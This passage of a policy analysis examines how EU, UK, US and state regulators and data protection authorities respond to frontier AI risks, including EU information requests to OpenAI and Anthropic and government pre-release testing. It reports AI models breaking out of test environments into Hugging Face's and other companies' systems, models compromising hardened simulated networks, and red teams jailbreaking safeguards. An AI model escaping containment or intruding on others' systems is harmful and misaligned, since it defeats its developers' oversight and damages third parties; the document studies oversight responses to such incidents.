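For the safety questions, by contrast, Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in very close dialogue with them in recent months. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, reports that the August requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the Office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a request. If they did not, two companies whose models had just broken into other organisations avoided the first round of formal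 questions because they were already talking to the regulator.

There is a reasonable case for this approach. The Office has few staff and gains little by demanding documents it already has. The approach also follows Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to start with persuasion when a firm cooperates. But a company can cooperate in meetings and still run its tests in an insecure environment. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had given the Office a specific reason to ask about their test environments.

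### From warnings to formal questions

The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

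A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission continued to talk to OpenAI and other leading developers, now about planned changes to how they align and control their models.

On 14 October, Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

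It is unclear when the Office reached this view. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg places the requests in October. But in a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, which were also the safety topics of the August requests. Some of the questions to the two companies may therefore have gone out earlier.

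Both companies have replied, but the Commission has not published what it learned. In early December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was still assessing the replies and had "only sent requests for information", so it had not yet opened formal proceedings.

The Commission's questions suggest some of what the talks had left unclear. It wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the requests also covered whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

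The Office asked these basic questions in the autumn, although the companies had reported the incidents by the end of July. The talks may not have produced clear answers, or the Office may have already known the answers and wanted them in a form it could use in a legal case.

The panel had met that day to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the experts were concerned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported. If the experts are right, asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on two known break-ins addresses only part of the problem.

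### Does the Act cover models in testing?

To fine either company, the Commission would have to show that the AI Act covered the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Küsters argues that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls under this exemption, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. On this reading, Article 55(1)(c)'s duty to report serious incidents would not apply either, because it covers only models already on the market. OpenAI would then have had no clear channel for reporting the break-in to the AI Office.

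Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees. He told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

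The Commission told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Article 55(1)(b) supports this because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. On this view, the company's offence is failing to assess and reduce the risk that a model might escape from a test, even if the law allows the test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

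A Commission official gave Euronews a narrower version, saying the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase but could enforce it once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the incident had affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The two versions lead to different results when a developer tests a dangerous model in a badly secured environment and, by luck, it does not get out. If the duties apply throughout a model's life, the developer may already have broken the law. On the official's version, the Commission has to wait until the model reaches somebody else's systems. This reading may be easier to reconcile with Article 2(8), but it makes the developer's liability depend on luck and gives the Office a weak basis for asking about test environments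 before anything goes wrong.

The exemption may matter less in OpenAI's case than the debate suggests. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released in Europe. Article 2(8) exempts only testing that precedes a model's release, so OpenAI had duties to secure Sol and report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI could still argue that the more capable, unreleased model was responsible for the break-in.

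The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This may not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its models to enter Hugging Face's systems.

On balance, the Commission has a stronger case on risk assessment than on incident reporting, because Article 55 mentions development in the risk assessment duty but not in the reporting duty. No court has ruled on either. The timing may also weaken the Commission's case, since the break-ins happened before its powers began on 2 August. Its case would be stronger if it could show that a company's precautions were still inadequate after that date.

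Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested another approach to Soares, which is to check whether the companies have kept their commitments under the Code of Practice. These include reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Companies that use the Code to show compliance can hardly object when the Commission checks whether they have followed it.

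Pandit also wants regulators to say in advance which measures they might require, such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. He warned that a developer facing a market restriction can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. New models appear every few months, so an order that names a single model could soon be irrelevant.

### Staffing and speed

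Critics doubted that the AI Office had enough people for this work. A few days before the powers began, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported that the unit in charge of them had 36 staff. More than 30 companies received requests in August, which left roughly one person per company, even with nobody assigned to testing models or investigating incidents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

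Virkkunen gave somewhat higher figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. The Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, and most of the unit had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The total includes people who promote the use of AI or work on AI in health care, so it is not a good measure of supervisory capacity. The safety unit would have to grow to several times its size to reach Pour Demain's target, unless the target also counts lawyers and other staff outside the unit.

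The Office can call on the 60 experts of the Scientific Panel, and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on the models. These channels may be especially valuable because they let the Office hear about incidents from someone other than the developer. The RubyGems incident, for example, became public only because outsiders investigated it.

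Others wanted faster and stronger action. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office already had the legal powers it needed, but that the Commission had to give it the political backing, resources and expertise "to act immediately". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, wrote that information requests were a necessary first step but were not enough on their own to enforce the Act. The Commission answered in September that the EU had "everything in place" and that it was fully enforcing the Act.

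The report of formal requests came 85 days after OpenAI's admission, and Bloomberg reported 51 days later that formal investigations were close. California, by comparison, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. But the Commission had no enforcement powers for the first 12 days after the admission, and EU competition investigations often last years. Four and a half months is not slow by that standard, although developers release new models at much shorter intervals.

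### Whether the earlier dialogue made a difference

The earlier dialogue probably delayed formal enforcement against OpenAI and Anthropic by a few weeks. The Commission sent requests to other companies on 24 August. If it first sent them to these two in mid-October, waiting for voluntary documents delayed them by about seven weeks. The delay was shorter if some of the questions went out in August, and the legal dispute or the shortage of staff may have caused part of it.

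A seven-week delay does little harm in Scholz's game, because at his discount factor of 0.8 per year it reduces the weight a firm gives to a penalty by only about 3 per cent. Incidents that the regulator never hears about matter far more, so the most serious failure of the talks was that they produced no formal report on the RubyGems incident in the four months before outside researchers revealed it.

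The talks may also have saved time in ways outsiders cannot see. The companies themselves told the Commission about both July incidents, and officials who already knew how the two companies tested their models could write more precise questions. But no public evidence suggests that any formal step came sooner as a result.

Close contact with the Commission kept some companies off the August list, which gives other developers a reason to start talking to it. Such contact did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic once the Office found their documents inadequate. This matters more, because a developer that expected meetings to protect it indefinitely would have little reason to share useful information in them.

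## Government testing agreements in the United Kingdom and the United States

The EU's AI Office gained the power to demand access to a model in August 2026. By then the British and American governments had been testing unreleased models for about two years under agreements with developers, although no statute entitled them to. The British arrangement still depends on developers' goodwill, while the American one has also depended, since June 2026, on what the government might do to a company that refuses.

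### How the British institute works with developers

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the British government, founded in 2023. It is not a regulator and cannot fine a company or delay a release. Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give it models before release under voluntary agreements. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model from a Western company, and that only the American government had anything similar.

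In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had given the institute and its American counterpart unreleased versions of their safeguards, models with some protections switched off, and internal documents. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, by the British lawyer Whittaker, presents this work as a voluntary effort to strengthen safeguards. A tester with only the public version cannot tell whether a refusal means the model lacks the ability or a safeguard blocked the answer. The institute can measure what the model is able to do by testing it with the safeguards off, then turn them on to measure how much work it takes to get around them.

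The institute reports its findings directly to the company. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that the companies try to fix what it finds and then "report something back to us".

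Developers made changes in response to some of these reports. OpenAI said in 2025 that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had used some of them to fix its software and retrain its classifiers. The American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker who exploited both flaws and also tricked the AI could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said that one of the testers' findings had led it to restructure its safeguards.

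No comparable change has been traced to the EU's Signatory Taskforce, probably because the Taskforce offers interpretations of a code, while the institute presents a working attack that an engineer can reproduce and cannot easily dispute. However, the companies decided which fixes to describe, and their blog posts would not mention findings they chose to ignore. The fixes also do not carry over reliably to the next model, since the six-hour break-in came months after these improvements.

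The public sees only part of this work. The institute publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on research on more than 30 frontier systems, and it sometimes publishes results for a named model. But when the New York Times watched a system give step-by-step instructions for making a lethal substance at home, it agreed not to name the system for safety reasons. Withholding the name protects people until the company has fixed the problem, but it also protects the company from its customers' reaction. Outsiders cannot check when the safety reason no longer applies.

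### What the December 2026 tests found

For example, the institute used this access to test whether either of two OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network without human help.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the most capable model the AI Security Institute had tested. According to the institute, it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

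The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

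| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, with no planted weakness |
| Most successful model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Result | 3 of 10 attempts | Every completed run |

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra won 12 times out of 12. A model that succeeds four times in five would still win all twelve about 7 per cent of the time, so the result does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails. But at the rate of three in ten that Mythos Preview achieved in April against a much easier network, twelve wins in a row would happen about once in two million tries. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, which almost any criminal could afford.

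The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore show what the models could do if somebody got around the safeguards or stole the models, not how likely a ChatGPT user is to break into a company's systems.

In August, OpenAI warned that Astra might be "Critical" for cyberattacks. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI normally judges for itself whether a model has passed a threshold, but in this case the institute, an outsider with its own test and no stake in the launch, concluded that its results supported the Critical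 rating.

The results were also useful to people outside the agreement. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess now how well they could withstand an attack. The speed of progress had surprised the institute itself, according to the AFP report in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If the best-informed testers outside the companies were surprised, a government that relied on published research would have been even further behind.

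### What the institute cannot do

If the institute had found that a model OpenAI rated as safe could break into hardened networks, it could have told the company and ministers and published the result, but it could not have required OpenAI to add a safeguard or delay the release by a week.

The agreements also let the developer decide which version of a model to hand over and how long before launch. A company that is behind schedule might allow three days for tests that need three weeks. The institute cannot impose penalties, so a developer will keep sharing models only as long as the benefits of testing outweigh the staff time, delay and embarrassment. Those benefits are substantial and include free work by specialists who know what foreign intelligence services can do. But the institute has a reason to limit the embarrassment to developers, which may affect what it publishes.

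Most AI systems do not need approval from other British authorities before release. In February 2026, members of both houses of Parliament asked the minister, Narayan, which regulators could block an AI system before deployment. According to the uncorrected transcript, published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan pointed to conditions on automated decision-making in a 2025 data law and said that in most other areas regulators assess compliance after release. One member, Shami Chakrabarti, compared this with medicines, which need approval before anyone can sell them. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet. Instead of requiring prior approval, the government relied on the institute's tests before release and ordinary law enforcement afterwards.

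That combination works only if the findings reach someone with the power to act on them. Narayan said the institute often talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute praised the testers' technical ability in a July 2026 report but found them dependent on companies' cooperation and disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated AI regulator that can compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when it identifies harm.

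A committee of the House of Commons reached a similar view in November. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British oversight. Besides the lack of a statutory power to examine models, they include:

- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- no controls on how companies use and contain models internally
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
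- no power to stop a dangerous model
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The gap on internal use matters especially since the summer of 2026, when models broke into other organisations during companies' own tests. An institute that receives a finished model shortly before launch would have learned about those tests only if the developers chose to mention them.

The main argument against legal powers is that they could damage a relationship that works, since engineers may be more guarded with people who could fine their company. This concern is serious because the institute has learned a great deal from access that a law would probably not specify in such detail. But a power to demand access can be separate from a power to punish. Britain's air accident investigators can compel airlines to produce evidence, but they do not assign blame or impose penalties. The institute could likewise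 have a legal right to test, while a different body decides what to do about the results. Developers who already cooperate would notice little change, and the right would matter mainly when a company refuses.

### Where British legislation stands

The government has not yet committed to such a law. Narayan told Sandle in August that Britain would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough, but that the outcome mattered more than the mechanism. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling in early October to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

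On 12 October ministers announced a package of AI security measures. It included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster (2026) in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Five weeks later the Commons committee still found that nobody in Britain had a statutory power to examine a model, so the central gap remained. Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a response is due around mid-January 2027.

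### The American agreements and the June order

The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to match the Trump administration's priorities, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before their public release and research AI security with the companies.

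Up to this point, the American arrangement closely resembled the British one. It changed after Anthropic announced in April that Mythos had unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary channel for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had set the pre-release period at 90 days, according to a commentary quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

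The framework applies to "covered frontier models", a term the order leaves undefined, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes, and which officials were to define later. Once a model is covered, its developer works with the government and selected "trusted partners" to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids, before everyone else gets the model. This early access makes sense because, if a new model can find thousands of unknown software flaws, grid operators benefit greatly from using it for a month before attackers can.

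Vinh Nguyen, a former intelligence official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, considered the definition the most important part of the order and the hardest to carry out. In the Council's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, he notes that frontier systems are probabilistic and opaque, which makes their abilities hard to define. A developer also has to know whether its model is covered before it can decide whether to offer the model for review, but the test for coverage is classified.

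The order did not require anyone to take part, and it stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful Mythos 5, a week after Trump signed the order. Three days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter telling it to suspend access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including its own foreign employees, as quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Lutnick relied on export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. The letter stemmed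 from a disagreement about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which the government thought adversaries could exploit.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Customers in allied countries were cut off without warning and did not regain access until the government lifted the controls on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey.

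The government acted before the new voluntary framework existed, using a power unrelated to testing agreements. For other developers, the most informative part of the episode was probably that Anthropic lost its two best products overnight even though it already had a testing agreement and had cooperated with CAISI since 2024.

OpenAI was the next to release a major model. It had shown the government GPT-5.6 in advance and planned to release it to the public on 26 June. Instead, at the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this bad news and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had told the company it could go ahead.

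A request to OpenAI was enough, without a letter like the one Anthropic received, because OpenAI had seen what happened to its main rival two weeks earlier. In terms of the enforcement pyramid, officials stayed on the bottom step with OpenAI, and their request carried weight because they had just used a step near the top with Anthropic.

### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the United States now licenses AI models without admitting it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, refers to the administration's "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner makes the argument at greater length in an August article for the Center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, writing that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the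 president decide which standards a model must meet, who can use it early, and when the public gets it. Congress never authorised these powers. A programme is not really voluntary when the government punishes one company for not doing as it asks and presses others to join.

People with quite different politics agreed. A commentator in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted "involuntary licensing" when Trump signed the order, and wrote on 26 June that the prediction had come true. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

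The administration says, as the order does, that developers take part voluntarily and that no licence exists. This is legally correct, since no law obliges a company to submit a model, and OpenAI could have refused the request. The export controls also had their own legal basis, although using them against an AI model was unusual, and the government lifted them after 19 days. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

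Conner's argument is convincing about GPT-5.6. Its developer delayed a finished product because officials asked it to and released it once they agreed, which for the company amounts to needing a licence. It is less clear that two episodes within a month make a licensing system. If later developers also waited for approval, that would be evidence of one, but the secrecy around the framework makes this hard to find out.

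Calling the American system "licensing" overstates how predictable it is. Someone who applies for a licence to sell a medicine knows what to prove, roughly how long the decision will take and how to appeal against a refusal. American AI developers know none of these things. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the fact. It also suggested that the government was retaliating against Anthropic after months of conflict over safeguards on military uses of Claude. That suspicion may be wrong, but without published criteria neither Anthropic nor the government can show whether the company was treated differently from others.

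### What secrecy costs

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November. The unknowns Conner lists include which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it.

A developer that plans to release a model on 1 September, for example, has to hand it over by 2 August to give the government 30 days. It doesn't know which test result would make the model "covered", so it must either submit everything it builds or ask an official and rely on an informal answer. A large company with an office in Washington can ask, but a smaller one may not know whom to call, and most of its engineers lack the security clearances needed to read the answer. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports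 that companies were also unsure what they would get in return for early access.

Unpredictable enforcement can also make firms behave worse. In Scholz's game, if a strict response is just as likely after compliance as after evasion, the firm does better by evading in every round, because compliance no longer earns it leniency. AI developers are more likely to put effort into pleasing particular officials than to defy the government openly, and pleasing officials may have little to do with making a model safer. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "almost vibes-based system," PYMNTS reported.

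The public loses more than the developers do, because it cannot tell whether a model on sale passed a government test, failed one or was never tested. Conner raises the possibility that a president could secretly let one political party use a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nothing published would prevent it.

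Some secrecy is justified, because a published test of hacking ability could guide attackers, and developers might train their models to score below its threshold. But the government can keep the test secret and still publish the rules around it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests publishing the type and level of capability that triggers a review, as export controls already do with the processing speed of chips. Publishing deadlines, grounds for refusal and a route of appeal would not help attackers either. Conner wants Congress to go further and give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

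The main merit of the American approach is speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release. The European Commission, which has published procedures and a full set of powers, had not opened a formal investigation more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in. A government that believes a model is dangerous cannot wait that long. The EU's rules include an emergency procedure, so published rules can in principle allow fast action, but the Commission has not yet used it.

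American secrecy is a problem for Britain too. Conner says it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The June letter, read literally, already barred sharing Fable and Mythos with British testers, because they are foreign nationals. The British institute's early access therefore depends on both the US government and the developers, and neither has a legal duty to maintain it. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

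### New York and California

New York and California have chosen more conventional methods. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates an office to oversee large AI developers within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. According to the governor's announcement, the office will assess the developers and publish a report every year. Developers will have to publish their safety protocols, as they must under California's SB 53, and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The attorney general can sue developers that fail to report or make false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

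The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has no record to judge. Under the act, the office cannot hold back a model, which Lutnick did with one letter. But developers can read their obligations to the office, and the public will learn something from the annual reports about how developers are doing. Companies will also have a legal duty to tell the state when something has gone wrong, which they do not have under the arrangements with CAISI and the British institute.

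California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state will have to prove this in public before a judge independent of the governor, and OpenAI can contest every point. If the case goes ahead, California can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, so it may learn things about OpenAI's test environments that the company never volunteered to any government. The process could take years, and OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times by then.

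## Data protection authorities and AI developers in Ireland and Italy

European data protection authorities began dealing with AI developers more than three years before the AI Office could compel them to answer questions. The authorities all apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but in different ways. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) prefers to talk to companies before they launch products. Italy's authority, the Garante, first barred ChatGPT from processing Italians' data and then discussed terms.

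### Why the GDPR covers AI models

The GDPR applies when an organisation processes personal data. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines personal data as any information about a living person, and processing as "doing something with" it, such as collecting, storing or using it. A developer that copies Facebook posts into a training set does all three, even if the posts were public. Running the model also involves personal data, because users enter details about themselves and others, and the answers may describe real people.

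The developer therefore needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. For training, most developers rely on "legitimate interests", which lets an organisation use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Those people have a right to object, but its usefulness depends largely on whether they hear about the training in time and can find the objection form.

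The GDPR also determines which authority takes the lead. Under an arrangement known as the one-stop shop, a company with its main EU office in Ireland deals mostly with the DPC, even about users in Spain or Poland. Google, Meta, Microsoft and many other American companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. A company with no EU office may have to deal with every national authority.

### How the DPC supervises

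The DPC separates supervision from its formal inquiries and describes supervision as a "voluntary, engagement-driven model". A company sends briefings and risk assessments for a planned product, and officials reply with recommendations, aiming to change the design before the company starts processing personal data.

From 2021 to 2025, the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, and most of the exchanges ended in recommendations. In *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, Linkomies reports that a deputy commissioner put AI at 25 per cent of the authority's contact with companies and generative AI at 79 per cent of that share. Generative AI would then account for about a fifth of all its contact with companies. The DPC has entered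 the method for an international privacy award (Data Protection Commission, *Global Awards Entry Form 2025*, 2025).

### Meta's pause and return

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. The DPC objected to parts of the plan. On 14 June, less than two weeks before Meta's new policy was due to take effect, the DPC announced that Meta had paused the plan. *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (Data Protection Commission, 2024) attributes the pause to "intensive engagement" between the two.

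Meta also faced pressure from outside the talks. That month noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed complaints in 11 European countries asking the authorities to stop the plan, SpaceDaily reported. Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI (2024), wrote that the legal basis for training AI on personal data "remains open". Nobody outside Meta can tell how much the DPC's private objections contributed to the pause.

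In September 2024, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, for an opinion on AI training. The Board replied in December with Opinion 28/2024, which covers three main questions:

- **Does a trained model still contain personal data?** It may. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting someone's data from it, whether on purpose or through ordinary use.
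- **Can a developer rely on legitimate interests?** It can if it passes a three-step test. It must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and people's rights must not outweigh it.
- **What if the training was unlawful?** Later use of the model may be unlawful too, unless the model is anonymous. An authority can order the developer to delete the training data or even the model.

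In Meta's case, the second step is to determine whether the company could build a comparable model with less personal data. The third includes considering whether someone who posted about a divorce in 2012 could reasonably have expected Meta to train a model on the post. Safeguards, such as an easy way to object before training starts, can affect this assessment. The Board neither approved nor prohibited Meta's plan, but it gave the authorities a common test and Meta a good idea of what to improve.

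Meta came back with a revised plan, and the DPC made further recommendations after hearing from the other authorities. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed:

- It sent notices to all users in both 2024 and 2025.
- It simplified the objection form and made it work inside the apps and across Europe.
- It gave users more notice and kept the form available for over a year.
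- It explained how to make all past posts private, which keeps them out of training.
- It updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's output.
- It revised its risk assessments and its legal justification.

Meta planned to start training on 27 May 2025, almost a year after the pause. The DPC also required a report by that October on how well the safeguards worked. Other authorities were less reassured. The Belgian, Dutch and Hamburg authorities had warned users about Meta's plans in April, Euronews (2025) reported. An Icelandic government notice on Island.is, *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence* (2025), told people to object by the end of May because their posts might otherwise enter the training data and could not then be removed.

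Most of these changes made it easier to refuse, but Meta would still use a person's posts unless that person objected. noyb argued that the law required Meta to ask for consent first, and in May it sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. The difference matters most for people who never open such notices, since their posts would stay out of training only if Meta had to ask for consent.

A German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the planned start. It accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, took the safeguards into account and noted that its view matched the DPC's. The changes Meta had made during its talks with the DPC thus helped it in court. But the court made only a preliminary assessment, because these were urgent proceedings.

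### X and Grok

On 7 May 2024, the social network X began using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) told the High Court that X had refused its requests to stop using the posts or to delay Grok's next version, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). In August, the DPC asked the court for an urgent order under section 134 of the Data Protection Act, a power it had never used before.

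Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed up to 1 August, as reported in The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024). On 4 September it made that undertaking permanent, and its lawyer said X had already deleted the data. The DPC then agreed to end the case.

An undertaking to a court is stronger than a promise to a regulator because a company that breaks it risks punishment for contempt. In this respect it resembles the binding commitments that the AI Act allows. But X's undertaking covered less than three months of posts, and its reported terms did not require X to delete any model it had already trained on them. The case ended before a judge decided whether X was entitled to train on users' posts.

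In April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into that question. It opened another in February 2026 after Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, a scandal described in Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026). Such inquiries are slow, and the DPC's inquiry into WhatsApp's privacy notices ran from December 2018 to August 2021. At that pace, the first Grok inquiry would end around December 2027, long after X had moved on to newer versions of the model.

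X responded differently in November 2026, when the DPC asked it to stop training models on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice after the DPC's request, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The 2024 court case may have made the DPC's requests more credible, as Scholz's model of repeated enforcement would predict. But X may also have found this practice harder to defend or less valuable.

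The problem went beyond X. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could read, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December. If Anna lets an agent sort her email, for example, the agent also reads what Ben wrote to her, though Ben has not agreed to this. The DPC told the companies that training on such messages would break the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Several companies also made commitments about sensitive information such as health data, but those talks continue. The DPC did not name the companies but threatened further action if necessary.

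### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. No other country's authority was OpenAI's lead regulator yet, so the Garante could act alone. OpenAI cut off access in Italy almost immediately.

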